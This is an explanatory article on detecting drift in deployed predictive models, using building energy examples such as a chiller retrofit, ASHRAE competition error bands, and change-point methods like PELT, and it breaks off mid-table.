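# Detecting When a Deployed Predictive Model No Longer Applies

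## What it means for a model to stop applying

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past data, that uses inputs observable today to estimate something nobody can observe yet. Grid operators use such models to predict tomorrow's electricity demand from the calendar and the weather, and doctors use them to estimate the likelihood of an illness from symptoms. The *outcome* (a "label" in machine learning) is the true value of the predicted quantity, once known. The *prediction error* (a "residual" in statistics) is the difference between the outcome and the prediction. A model in daily use keeps producing predictions as long as it receives inputs, whether or not the process behind the data has changed, and the predictions look much the same either way.

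To fit a model, an analyst chooses a formula with adjustable numbers, and an algorithm sets those numbers so that the predictions are as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. The fitted model captures a regularity that held in the record but may not reflect any cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of an image classifier that relies on green pasture to recognise cows and so fails on a cow standing on a beach. Even a regularity that does reflect a cause lasts only as long as that cause does. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes the assumption in classical machine learning that training data, test data and the data met in use all come from one unchanging distribution. When that assumption fails, a good score on historical test data is no guide to the model's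 accuracy today.

The lockdowns of 2020 abruptly changed the relationship between electricity demand and the inputs used to forecast it. French forecasting models relied on calendar and weather information and on years of past demand. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) report in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* that these models performed poorly from the start of the pandemic. A mild Tuesday in April no longer implied the same demand as it had in earlier years.

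### A building with a new chiller

A smaller case shows the mechanism more exactly. Suppose an office building uses 500 kWh of electricity a day for lighting, lifts and computers, plus 20 kWh for cooling for every degree by which the day's average outdoor temperature exceeds 18°C:

daily use = 500 + 20 × max(0, temperature − 18)

Energy engineers have fitted formulas of this family for decades. Gondian and Thiery (2026) give the general version in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*. It has a base load, a slope for cold days, a slope for warm days and the two temperatures at which heating and cooling begin. Engineers call it a "change-point model", where a change point is a temperature at which the line bends. In statistics, *change point* has an unrelated meaning, the moment at which the properties of a series change.

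Now the owner replaces the chiller, which raises the efficiency (heat removed divided by electricity consumed) from 3.2 to 4.8. For each degree, the old chiller used 20 kWh of electricity to remove 64 kWh of heat. The new one removes the same heat with 64 ÷ 4.8, or about 13.3 kWh, which is a third less, but the model still contains the old slope of 20 kWh per degree.

| Average outdoor temperature | Model's prediction (kWh) | Meter after the retrofit (kWh) | Prediction error (kWh) |
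|---|---|---|---|
| 15°C | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 20°C | 540 | 527 | −13 |
| 28°C | 700 | 633 | −67 |
| 33°C | 800 | 700 | −100 |

On a 15°C day the model is still exactly right, because the chiller is off. If the owner installs the new chiller in October, the model may stay right all winter, and the first noticeable error will come months after the change. Even then, detecting the change requires comparing the meter reading with the prediction, because the reading is ordinary by itself. The meter shows 700 kWh on a 33°C day, the same as on a 28°C day with the old chiller.

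Whether the 67 kWh gap counts as a failure depends on what the model is for. Someone who used the model to buy tomorrow's electricity has bought too much, but an engineer measuring what the retrofit saved needs this gap. Gondian and Thiery describe fitting a *baseline model* to data from before the retrofit, using it to estimate what the building would have consumed without the retrofit, and adding up the differences between that estimate and the meter readings. The engineer's savings figure can be wrong if something else changes, such as a tenant giving up two floors. The effect of such a *non-routine event*, which is caused neither by the retrofit nor by any of the model's inputs, is included in the savings figure unless someone notices it.

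### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relationship

The new chiller brings about a *regime shift*, a lasting and usually abrupt change in the process that produces the data. To see what such a change does to a model, it helps to split the data into two parts. Write *x* for the inputs and *y* for the outcome. The probability of meeting a given pair is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

where P(x) describes how often each input occurs and P(y | x) describes which outcomes go with it. An *input shift* alters P(x) and leaves P(y | x) alone, as when a hot summer brings more 33°C days to a building that responds to heat as it always did. A *relationship change* alters P(y | x), and the retrofit is one, since a 28°C day now goes with 633 kWh where it used to go with 700. Both can happen together.

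Input shift is also called covariate shift, virtual drift or data drift, and relationship change is also called real drift or concept drift. "Concept drift" is the most confusing of these terms because papers define it differently. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, apply it to any change in P(x, y). Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, reserve it for a relationship change and complain that many methods advertised as detecting concept drift monitor only the inputs.

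An input shift causes errors where the model never learned the relationship properly, whereas a relationship change causes errors even where it did. For example, a model fitted only to data from November to March would contain a flat line at 500 kWh, since no day in its record was warm enough for cooling. On the first 28°C day it would be wrong by 200 kWh, three times the error that the retrofit causes, even though nothing in the building had changed. *Adapting to Change* (Raisch, Langtry and colleagues, 2025), which simulated single-family houses over five to seven years, treats the seasons as this kind of problem, most serious when the model has less than a year of data.

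Whether a change is an input shift or a relationship change also depends on what the analyst chose to measure. Suppose the chiller's efficiency were itself an input, and the formula read 500 + 64 × max(0, temperature − 18) ÷ efficiency. This formula holds before and after the retrofit, so the move from 3.2 to 4.8 is an input shift and the prediction stays correct. (An algorithm trained only on data with an efficiency of 3.2 could not have learned the division, so an engineer would have to supply it.) Raisch and colleagues follow the same logic when they class a change of occupants as a relationship change, because their model's inputs are temperatures, sunshine and the heating control signal, with nothing about the people in the house. They class a new heating system as an input shift, because their model predicts room temperature and the new system does not alter how the house holds heat.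 In a model that predicts electricity use, however, new cooling plant is a relationship change unless efficiency is an input.

Barboza and colleagues build on this observation by classifying changes by cause. They separate changes in variables the model receives from *latent* changes in variables it does not. In their medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes and no one records severity, the link between treatment and recovery in the data will change, although the treatment works exactly as before. For prediction, this is a relationship change like any other, but someone deciding whether to keep prescribing the treatment would wrongly conclude that its effect had changed.

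In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared 172 pairs of naturally differing data distributions from 8 tabular datasets. They found that relationship changes were the most common kind of shift, although research has concentrated on input shifts. This is a reason not to assume that monitoring the inputs will be enough, though eight datasets are a narrow base for a general claim and the study doesn't give a rate for buildings.

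### How a change unfolds

Changes differ in speed as well as in kind. Cerqueira and colleagues give every change a start and an end, and call it *abrupt* when the two coincide, as when a contractor switches the building to the new chiller over a weekend. In a *gradual* change, the old and new states coexist for a while before the new one takes over, as they would if the contractor alternated the two machines daily during testing and then used the new one more and more. Many authors use a separate term, *incremental*, for a slow change through intermediate states, such as scale building up in the old chiller and lowering its efficiency from 3.2 to 3.0 over several years. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, note that some researchers treat this as a type of gradual change. In both gradual and incremental changes, the early errors are small or rare, and easy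 to mistake for noise.

A *recurring* change returns the data to a state they have been in before. Khan and Sadaoui mention holiday spending, and an example for buildings is a school that empties every August. A model with calendar inputs can still predict well through such changes, but one that has just been refitted to the empty weeks can predict poorly when the school fills again.

*Temporary* changes are harder to deal with, because nobody knows when they begin that they are temporary. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) treats the lockdowns as a sudden break that did not persist, and estimates that demand fell during them by 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany. The break was difficult to capture even though the study's model used the lockdown dates, which no forecaster had in March 2020. Prabowo, Chen and colleagues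 (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, show that a disruption that looks temporary can leave a regime shift, since electricity use at a building complex in central Melbourne changed in the first lockdown and did not fully return to its earlier pattern after restrictions ended.

### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

Papers on detection often describe a method as unsupervised, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that no one has marked where the changes are. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) uses it this way, contrasting supervised methods, which train on series with labelled change points, with unsupervised methods, which have to find the change points from the statistics of the series alone. The word can also mean that outcomes are unavailable or arrive too late to be useful.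 Olteanu, Rossi and Yger (2022), in *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection*, use the first meaning for change-point detection and the second for drift detection.

Change-point detection on prediction errors is unsupervised in the sense that nobody has marked when the change occurred, but it still requires observed outcomes. Suppose an engineer subtracts the chiller model's predictions from a year of meter readings and runs a change-point algorithm on the resulting errors. The algorithm can search for a change without the date of the retrofit, but the errors cannot be computed without the meter readings.

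Outcomes often do arrive, but late. A building with a monthly bill gets its outcomes up to a month after the predictions, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Cerqueira and colleagues consider it impractical to monitor accuracy when the wait is long. The alternative is to watch the inputs or the predictions for signs of trouble. In the chiller example, neither would show signs of trouble, because the predictions depend only on the weather, which a chiller does not alter.

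### False alarms and detection delay

Even when every outcome is known, a detector has to distinguish a change from ordinary scatter. A real building's energy use does not fall exactly on a straight line, and a day 67 kWh below the prediction might just be a quiet Friday. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when no relevant change has occurred, and the *detection delay* is the time between a change and the alarm it triggers. Requiring more evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms from runs of quiet Fridays, but it lengthens the detection delay because the evidence takes time to accumulate.

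Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, use simulated data to illustrate the trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. Their observations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1 until step 500, when the average rises to 0.1, a shift far too small to see on a plot. The detector keeps a running score of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change much sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at step 112, nearly 400 steps before the change.

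Better algorithms can improve the bargain but cannot abolish it. When false alarms are rare, say a fraction α of observations, Xie and colleagues give the shortest achievable average delay, for the least favourable timing of the change, as roughly

delay ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ D

where D measures how different the data look after the change. For a shift of size δ in normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, D equals δ² ÷ 2σ². Suppose the chiller building's daily errors have a standard deviation of 40 kWh. Allowing a false alarm once in ten years instead of once a year then costs fewer than two extra days in steady 28°C weather, and about 41 extra days at 20°C, where the retrofit shows up as only 13 kWh. The calculation treats each day's error as independent of the last, which daily energy data seldom are, so the figures are only rough. The contrast between them is the useful part: the same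 retrofit is easy to detect in July and close to invisible in May.

Counting false alarms on real data requires knowing when the real changes happened, and usually nobody does. Gondian and Thiery discuss earlier tests on 537 commercial buildings, which researchers assumed had not changed between the fitting period and the test period. The best method's 95% intervals contained the true yearly consumption only 71% of the time. The intervals may have been too narrow, or some of the buildings may have changed after all, and there was no way to tell from the data. This is why so much of the evidence on detectors comes from simulations, or from real data into which researchers have inserted changes at dates they chose.

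### Four approaches

There are four broad ways to deal with a model that may have stopped applying. The first is to judge errors by size. *Limitations of machine learning for building energy prediction* (2021), for example, separates acceptable errors from moderate ones and from those so large that better modelling is unlikely to remove them. The second is to watch the sequence of errors for a change, either in a finished record or as each new outcome arrives. The third is to monitor without outcomes, using the inputs, the predictions or other features of the model's behaviour as a substitute for accuracy. The fourth is to update the model on a schedule or with every new batch of data, without checking for a change.

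## Sorting errors by size: acceptable, in-range and out-of-range

An analyst can judge errors by size without a theory of how the process changes. The analyst compares predictions with outcomes and treats the largest errors as evidence that the model does not apply in those cases. *Limitations of machine learning for building energy prediction* applies this method to the errors that remained in building energy predictions after thousands of people competed to remove them.

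### The Great Energy Predictor III competition

ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, ran the competition in late 2019 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (Miller, Arjunan and colleagues, 2020) reports that contestants received hourly readings for 2016 from 2,380 meters in 1,448 buildings at 16 locations, and had to predict the readings for 2017 and 2018. The meters recorded electricity, chilled water, steam and hot water. Contestants also received basic facts about the buildings, such as floor area, main use and year of construction. The organisers supplied the weather for all three years, so contestants did not have to forecast it. About 73% of the buildings were on university campuses. ASHRAE's two earlier contests, in the 1990s, had used three buildings in total. The 2019 competition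 drew 4,370 participants, who submitted 39,403 sets of predictions.

Kaggle scored the entries by root mean squared logarithmic error, or RMSLE:

RMSLE = √ average of [ln(prediction + 1) − ln(reading + 1)]²

The logarithms turn each gap into a ratio, which keeps a large hospital from outweighing a small library. Adding 1 is necessary because zero has no logarithm. On a 28°C day after the chiller retrofit, the old model predicts 700 kWh and the meter shows 633, so the logarithmic error is ln 701 − ln 634, or 0.10. On the 15°C, 20°C and 33°C days it is 0, 0.02 and 0.13. The RMSLE is the square root of the average of the four squared errors, or 0.08. An error of 0.3 would mean a prediction about 35% above the reading, or 26% below it.

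Because the errors are squared, a few very large ones can dominate the score. If the meter fails and shows zero on a day when the model predicts 500 kWh, the logarithmic error is 6.2. That one day adds as much to the average as about 4,000 days on which the prediction is 10% too high. The winning entry's final score was 1.231. If every error were the same size, that score would correspond to predictions more than three times the meter reading. But a minority of very bad readings can produce the same score even when most predictions are good.

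The error analysis sorts errors by a *scaled* RMSLE, so its thresholds do not translate directly into percentages. If the scaling halved every raw error, for instance, a scaled error of 0.3 would be a raw error of 0.6, and the prediction would be 82% too high instead of 35%.

### Three bands and the case for a limit

| Band | Scaled RMSLE | Share of test data | What the study expects |
|---|---|---|---|
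| Acceptable | 0.1 or less | 79.1% | Good enough already |
| In-range | Above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 16.1% | More data sources or better machine learning would probably help |
| Out-of-range | Above 0.3 | 4.8% | Accurate prediction is unlikely |

The names refer only to the size of the error. An *out-of-range error* can occur in ordinary weather, and does not mean that the model received an input outside its training range. The 4.8% averages about 420 hours a year per meter, or seventeen and a half days, though the differences between types of meter show that the errors were not spread evenly.

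The study pooled the competition's top 50 solutions, which supports the argument that better modelling will not remove the largest errors. Pooling tends to cancel mistakes peculiar to one model, so the error that remains is mostly shared by the models. The leading scores were also very close. The five prize-winners scored between 1.231 and 1.237, and the entry in 52nd place scored 1.25, less than 2% worse than the winner. In *Gradient boosting machines and careful pre-processing work best*, Miller, Hao and Fu (2022) surveyed teams from the top 5% and called the winning entries "near-optimal for the context and data provided". When the pooled prediction misses a meter badly for a month, a likely explanation is that something happened in the building that none of the inputs recorded, such as an engineer replacing a chiller in 2017, which models fitted to 2016 readings could not predict.

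That agreement is weaker evidence than fifty independent attempts would be. The leading teams mostly used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They also trained on the same year of data, with nearly the same inputs. Models this similar will make some of the same errors, and some of those errors could come from the method rather than the buildings.

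It is hard to tell what caused an error from its size alone, so the study also classifies errors by how long they last, whether they start abruptly or gradually, and whether they affect one building or several at a site. Fu and Miller (2021), in *Using Google Trends as a proxy for occupant behavior*, count an error as multi-building when more than 33% of the buildings at a site have errors at the same time. A short, abrupt error across a whole campus suggests a holiday. An abrupt error that lasts for months in a single building is more likely to mean new equipment, a departed tenant or a broken meter, and a slow drift in one building might be wear. These patterns only suggest a cause, so somebody still has to ask the building's manager.

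Unacceptable errors (in-range and out-of-range together) made up under 10% of the test data for electricity but more than 60% for hot water. Among building uses, the share ranged from less than 14% for public services to just over 46% for technology and science, possibly because laboratories keep less regular hours than town halls. Part of the gap for hot water may come from how error is measured. *The Building Data Genome Project 2* (Miller, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, 2020), which describes an open dataset containing much of the competition's data, reports many zero readings on meters related to heating and cooling, as expected when those systems are off. If a heating loop is idle in July and the model predicts 3 kWh, the logarithmic error is 1.39. Predicting 2,800 kWh for a building that uses 700 gives the same logarithmic error, although the 3 kWh mistake has no practical consequence.

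### Do more data sources remove in-range errors?

For in-range errors the study recommends new data or new methods, and Fu and Miller tested new data. A university building uses less energy during spring break, but a model given only the weather, the hour and the day of the week cannot predict the drop. Every campus has its own calendar, and collecting hundreds of them by hand is slow, so Fu and Miller used the volume of Google searches instead, reasoning that searches for "Microsoft Excel" fall when offices are closed.

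They downloaded daily search volumes for 39 topics in four countries and reduced each meter's hourly readings to one value a day. For each meter, they picked the topic whose search volume most closely followed the meter's energy use, and added that volume as a twelfth input to a contestant's published model. They trained the model on data from 2016 and tested it on data from 2017.

Only 293 of the 2,380 meters had a close match (R² above 0.8), and all but one of these measured electricity. For the closely matched electricity meters, the error fell by 24% on public holidays and by 3.5% during site-specific breaks. It rose by 0.3% on regular days and fell by 1.9% over the whole year. The error fell far more in some buildings, including one office where most of it came from holidays such as Thanksgiving and Christmas and the RMSLE dropped from 0.234 to 0.180. The error rose slightly for chilled-water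 meters with no good match, because their readings depend mostly on the weather and the extra input was noise.

On the closely matched meters, adding the search data lowered the model's RMSLE from 0.430 to 0.422. Fu and Miller also report that this raised the model to the standard of the competition's five winners, but the winners averaged 0.434, so the model was already ahead without the search data. The improvement on holidays is better evidence that the search data helped, since holidays are where a missing calendar should cause errors.

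The remedy has two limits. Search volumes for a whole country cannot show that one building has closed, so Fu and Miller claim an effect only on in-range errors that affect several buildings at once. They also standardised each topic by its average over the calendar year, which nobody knows until the year is over. An engineer can therefore use this input to calculate last year's savings, but would need a different version to forecast tomorrow's demand.

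Extra inputs can also make a model less accurate. *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data* (2026) increased the inputs of a gradient-boosting model from 14 to 30 by adding past weather and a fuller calendar. The error on clean data rose 4%, from 0.730 to 0.760. The test covered only twelve buildings and left the model's settings unchanged, and retuning them might have reversed the increase. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that in-range errors will shrink as inputs are added. A new input helps only if it carries information about what the model is missing, and for most of the meters in Fu and Miller's study, no search topic did.

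### Are out-of-range errors really beyond prediction?

The August 2021 preprint of *Limitations of machine learning for building energy prediction* described out-of-range errors as unlikely to be accurately predicted "regardless of innovation". The journal abstract, published in May 2022, omits that phrase. The claim is easier to defend without it, but still needs several qualifications.

The most important difference between the competition and daily use is feedback. Contestants had readings for 2016 and had to predict as far ahead as December 2018. Some found 2017 readings that a few sites had published online, but the organisers excluded those sites from the final score. The operator of a model in daily use can see yesterday's reading, or at worst last month's. Suppose the tenants of the office building move out in March 2017 and its use on cool days falls from 500 to 250 kWh. The model's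 logarithmic error on those days is 0.69, and in the competition it would stay there for 22 months. No one could have predicted the move from the inputs, but by May 2017 anyone with the meter readings could have predicted June's use. The error analysis puts the unforeseeable move and its predictable aftermath in the same band. How long an error lasts is therefore at least as informative as its size, because a model can learn a lasting change but can learn little from a single afternoon of large errors.

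Faulty meter readings can also cause large errors. The organisers warned contestants that the readings contained measurement error, and some mistakes in preparing the data were found only after the competition had begun. In the dataset paper, Miller and colleagues explain that several meters had readings in the wrong units, which they corrected in the open dataset but not in the competition's version. A wrong unit does little damage if it is wrong in every year, because the model learns from readings with the same mistake. But if a meter changes units or sticks halfway through 2018, its readings will be far from any sensible prediction, and the resulting errors count as failures of prediction even though the model may describe the building well.

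The best teams prepared their data in a way that made large errors on odd days more likely. Before fitting their models, they deleted strange stretches from the training data, which the second-placed team found by checking every building's readings by eye. This improved their scores, because a model fitted to typical days predicts typical days better. But nobody could delete the strange stretches from the test data, so the models made large errors on them. *ALDI++* (Quintana, Stoeckmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winning team's labels marked 6% of the training data as anomalous. That is close to the 4.8% of test data with out-of-range errors. The two figures measure different things in different years, so the similarity is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a few percent of any large collection of meter readings will look wrong to whoever examines it.

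Quintana and colleagues cite the error analysis as a guide to where better cleaning would help most, and name hot-water and steam meters among the difficult cases. They tested their own automatic cleaning method only on electricity data. It compares the shape of each day's energy use with what is normal for that weekday at the site, and removes the days that do not fit. A simplified version of the winning model had an RMSLE of 2.841 when trained with the winners' hand-made labels and 2.665 with the automatic ones, which is 6% lower. The automatic method took eight minutes, while the hand labelling had taken about eight hours.

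The method also threw away 44% of the training data, and agreed with the winners' labels only slightly more often than chance. Quintana and colleagues do not believe that 44% of the days were anomalous, and suggest that the method removed days that were merely unrepresentative. The result shows that the size of an error can depend on how someone cleaned the training data, as well as on the building. It cannot show that the leading entries could have been improved, because both versions of the simplified model scored far worse than the full winning entry.

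The competition's organisers presented the task as building a baseline model, but Kaggle scored the predictions against meter readings. If an owner had retrofitted one of the buildings in 2017, an entry that perfectly predicted what the building would have consumed without the retrofit would have lost points, and the savings would have appeared in the analysis as error.

The thresholds are also a choice, and moving the one at 0.3 for scaled error to 0.25 or 0.4 would change the 4.8%. RMSLE was used partly because the terms of a non-profit competition on Kaggle ruled out a custom measure. A ratio is a reasonable way to compare a library with a hospital, but it does not reflect what an error costs. A system that looked only for large errors would miss the chiller retrofit in the example, whose RMSLE of 0.08 over the four days would count as acceptable if the thresholds applied to unscaled errors.

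Finally, the classification sorts errors retrospectively, using known outcomes from two past years and fifty models for comparison. An operator who runs one model and sees a large error one day does not know whether the error will last, or whether other models would have made it too. The operator can use the bands to judge how serious an error is once the reading arrives, but not to predict one.

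These objections leave a narrower claim. The best entries had one year of readings, the weather and basic building data, but no later readings to learn from, and their pooled predictions were far off for about one reading in twenty. This is good evidence that such inputs leave out some events, but it isn't evidence that a model with other inputs would miss them too, or that their effects would remain unpredictable once new readings arrived.

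### Looking for breakouts in the readings

The Building Data Genome 2 dataset comes with a different kind of screening, which looks for changes in the readings without a prediction model. The dataset covers 3,053 meters in 1,636 buildings over 2016 and 2017, and includes water, gas and solar meters as well as the four types in the competition. The screening looks for *breakouts*, defined as shifts from one steady pattern to another with a transition in between. A building that changes its operating schedule, as educational buildings often do, would produce one.

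They used a free software package from Twitter that finds such shifts without labelled examples. They set its main parameter, the minimum length of a steady state, to 168 hourly readings, or one week. They then counted the breakouts on each meter and treated a higher count as a sign of more volatile consumption. The counts varied widely among electricity and steam meters and were more consistent among water and gas meters.

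A model can predict a meter well even if the search finds many breakouts in it. Electricity meters showed a broad range of volatility, yet electricity had the lowest rate of unacceptable errors in the competition. This is probably because many breakouts are recurring changes, such as university vacations, which a model with the right calendar can predict. The search will also miss changes that matter. It will miss a four-day closure, which is too short to form its own steady state, although a model that does not expect the closure will be wrong for four days. It will also miss a chiller replacement in October, at least until the weather turns warm.

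The counts therefore describe how unsettled a meter is, which helps an analyst decide where to look before fitting a model. To find out whether a particular model has stopped applying, the analyst can run the same kind of search on its prediction errors, which exclude the shifts the model predicts correctly.

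## Finding change points in past prediction errors

A single error is weak evidence that a model has stopped applying. Ordinary scatter could explain the 67 kWh gap on one 28°C day after the chiller retrofit, but it could hardly explain an average gap of 67 kWh over thirty such days in a row. If daily errors have a standard deviation of 40 kWh, the average of thirty has a standard error of only about 7 kWh. An analyst with the completed record can therefore compare the average errors for all the days before and after a candidate date.

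The dates of the change points can also help explain the errors. A building manager who doesn't know why a model did badly last year may well remember what happened in the second week of March. Anyone refitting the model can also use the dates to identify which readings come from the building as it is now.

Before estimating when a model's errors changed, an analyst can test whether they changed at all. *Tests for Constancy of Model Parameters Over Time* (Hjort and Koning, 2002) does this with running totals. Suppose a model's errors over eight days are 2, 3, 2, 3, 9, 10, 9 and 10 kWh. Their mean is 6, and the running total of the deviations from that mean is −4, −7, −11, −14, −11, −7, −4, 0. If the mean were constant, the total would tend to stay near zero, but here it falls steadily until day four and then rises steadily back to zero. Dividing the largest distance from zero, 14, by the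 standard deviation of the errors (3.54) and by √8, the square root of the number of days, gives 1.40. This is just above 1.358, which the statistic exceeds only 5% of the time when the series is constant. That threshold is for long series, so the eight days only illustrate the arithmetic. The paper also applies its tests to a case in which the Dutch Ombudsman opened an investigation because forecasts of the capacity needed for court-ordered psychiatric treatment had been poor. The tests found a break in the underlying process.

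### Segments, costs and penalties

To find out how many changes there were and when, the analyst divides the record into segments and looks for the division with the lowest total score:

total = sum of the segments' costs + β × number of change points

A segment's cost measures how badly a single description fits all its days. The simplest choice is the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean. The eight-day series has a cost of 100 as one segment. Splitting it after day four gives two segments with means of 2.5 and 9.5 and a total cost of 2. The split lowers the cost by 98 but adds one penalty, β, so the analyst keeps it if β is below 98.

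Without a penalty, the best segmentation puts every day in its own segment, giving a perfect but uninformative fit. On this series, that also happens whenever the penalty β is below 1/3. Any β between 1/3 and 98 gives a single change after day four.

With real errors, splitting at a true change may lower the cost by less than the penalty β. For 60 days at a steady 28°C with the chiller retrofit halfway through, splitting at the retrofit lowers the cost by about 42, with squared errors divided by their ordinary variance of 1,600. At a steady 20°C, where the gap is 13 kWh, it lowers the cost by only 1.6. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) sets β to 2p, where p is the number of parameters that each extra change adds. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets it to p × ln n, where n is the number of days. With one extra parameter, the penalty for 60 days is 2 under AIC and 4.1 under BIC,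 so with either one the search would find the retrofit in the hot weather and miss it in the mild weather.

Squared error responds only to changes in the mean. If a faulty control made the building use too much on some days and too little on others, the errors would still average zero. The Gaussian cost allows for this by giving each segment its own variance as well as its own mean:

cost = days in segment × [ln(variance of the segment) + 1]

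Up to a constant, the Gaussian cost of a segment is minus twice its log-likelihood under the best-fitting normal distribution. If the standard deviation of the errors rises from 40 to 80 kWh halfway through 200 days, a split lowers the Gaussian cost by about 45 and leaves the squared error almost unchanged. On the eight-day series, the split lowers the squared error by 98 and the Gaussian cost by 31, so a penalty suited to one cost can be wrong for another.

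### How PELT finds the best segmentation

A year of daily errors has 2³⁶⁴ possible segmentations, a number with 110 digits. An older method, optimal partitioning, avoids listing them by working through the record one day at a time. Let F(s) be the lowest total for the first s days. If the last change before day s came after day t, the days up to t must themselves be divided in the best possible way, so

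F(s) = smallest value, over all t before s, of [F(t) + cost of days t+1 to s + β]

with F(0) set to −β so that the first segment carries no penalty. The work still grows with the square of the record's length, because every new day requires a comparison with every earlier one.

PELT, which stands for pruned exact linear time, shortens the list of earlier days. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, proved that a candidate t can be dropped for good once

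F(t) + cost of days t+1 to s ≥ F(s)

provided that splitting a segment never raises its cost, which is true of squared error and of the Gaussian cost.

The eight-day series shows why this is safe. With β set to 10, a segmentation with no change has a cost of 34.8 by the end of day five. One with a change after day four has a cost of 11, made up of 1 for the first four days, 0 for day five and 10 for the penalty. Adding another change after day five would raise the second segmentation's cost to 21 and allow the later days to be fitted separately. The first segmentation has to fit one mean to the first five days and everything after them, so its cost will be at least 34.8 plus the cost of fitting the later days separately. This is higher than the second segmentation's cost whatever the later errors are, so PELT drops the first. PELT has also dropped days one, two and three by then, leaving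 only days four and five as possible dates for the latest change. PELT drops only candidates that cannot lead to the lowest cost, so its final answer is the same as that of the full search.

PELT's running time grows in proportion to the length of the record if changes keep occurring at a steady rate, but with the square of the length if PELT cannot drop any candidate change points. This hardly matters for one building's daily errors, since a year of them requires evaluating at most about 67,000 segments. A year of hourly errors could require evaluating 38 million, and an energy company may have thousands of buildings.

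The usual fast alternative to PELT is binary segmentation, which finds the best single change, then repeats the search within each part and never revisits an earlier choice. Killick and colleagues compared the two methods on hourly wave heights recorded in the North Atlantic from 2005 to 2012, to separate stormy periods from calm ones. PELT found 17 changes, while binary segmentation found six, none of them between 2008 and 2012. However, the two were about equally accurate in simulations with a fixed, small number of changes, which is closer to the case of a building with two or three events a year.

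### When the baseline model is meant to be wrong

An engineer estimating the savings from a retrofit wants the baseline model to have prediction errors afterward, because those errors measure the savings. The model predicts how much energy the building would have used with the old chiller, and that use can no longer be metered. Refitting the model to the new readings would remove the errors, leaving the engineer no way to measure the savings.

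A non-routine event can distort that measure. If the base load falls by 100 kWh a day when the tenant gives up two floors, the gap on a 28°C day grows from 67 to 167 kWh, and the engineer credits the chiller with two and a half times its real saving. On a 15°C day, when the chiller is off, the engineer still credits it with saving 100 kWh.

Engineers have mostly separated such events from the saving by hand, using site visits, interviews and their own judgement. Touzani, Ravache and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Change Detection of Building Energy Consumption*, tried to automate part of the work. They distinguish short events of a day or two, temporary events lasting weeks or months, and permanent ones. Their method looks for events after the retrofit, in four steps:

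1. Fit a baseline model to data from before the retrofit, usually a full year. Theirs used gradient boosting, with the time of the week and the outdoor temperature as inputs, plus a vacation indicator for schools.
2. Use it to predict each hour's consumption after the retrofit.
3. Reduce each day to one number, the dissimilarity between the 24 predicted values and the 24 metered ones.
4. Run PELT on the series of daily dissimilarities, with the Gaussian cost and a modified BIC penalty that also takes account of the segments' lengths.

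The third step uses a measure called CORT, after the temporal correlation it contains. If a and b are the two daily curves, and Δa and Δb are their changes from one hour to the next, then

CORT = Σ(Δa × Δb) ÷ √(ΣΔa² × ΣΔb²)

dissimilarity = [2 ÷ (1 + exp(CORT))] × √Σ(a − b)²

CORT is 1 when the curves rise and fall together and −1 when they move in opposite directions. The square root in the second line is the ordinary Euclidean distance. The factor in front of it is 0.54 when CORT is 1 and 1.46 when CORT is −1, so the same distance counts 2.7 times as much when the curves move in opposite directions. Touzani and colleagues give two example days that each save 360 kWh. On the first, metered use stays a constant amount below the predicted curve, and the dissimilarity is 39.5. On the second, the metered curve also has a different shape from the predicted one, and the dissimilarity is 180.4.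 More efficient lighting might produce the first pattern, and a change in opening hours is more likely to produce the second.

The measure could hide an event because it discards the sign of the gap. Suppose a retrofit saves 15 kWh every hour, and the owner then installs servers that use 30 kWh every hour. The meter goes from 15 kWh below the prediction to 15 kWh above it. Distance and shape stay the same, so PELT detects no change, although the apparent saving falls from 360 kWh a day to −360. An analyst could guard against this by also searching the signed daily errors.

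The method also assumes that the gap between predicted and metered energy use is stable when no event occurs. The chiller retrofit breaks this assumption because the gap it creates is zero in winter and 100 kWh on the hottest days. The search may therefore flag the start of summer as an event.

### A test on eight simulated buildings

To know the true dates, Touzani and colleagues simulated the buildings with EnergyPlus, which models a building's energy use hour by hour. They placed a primary school and a large office in each of Miami, Chicago, San Francisco and Phoenix. Each building's retrofit was either more efficient lighting or a more efficient chiller, and the simulations used different weather data before and after it. In two of the schools, the chiller's efficiency rose from 3.2 to 4.8, as in the office example. Each building then had one or two larger events, such as a cooling failure,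 summer classes, longer office hours, a fall in the number of occupants or a jump in the electricity used by plugged-in equipment.

Every building also had two short events, the American federal holidays in January and February. The baseline model treated them as ordinary days, but the simulated buildings were empty. The search had 31 dates to find, counting each holiday once and the start and end of each longer event separately. A date counted as found if the search placed a change within two days of it.

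Touzani and colleagues compared the CORT method with two simpler ones. The first replaced CORT with the Euclidean distance alone, and the second ran PELT on the raw daily consumption, with no baseline model.

| What PELT searched | Event dates found (of 31) | Dates flagged | False flags | Share of flags that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
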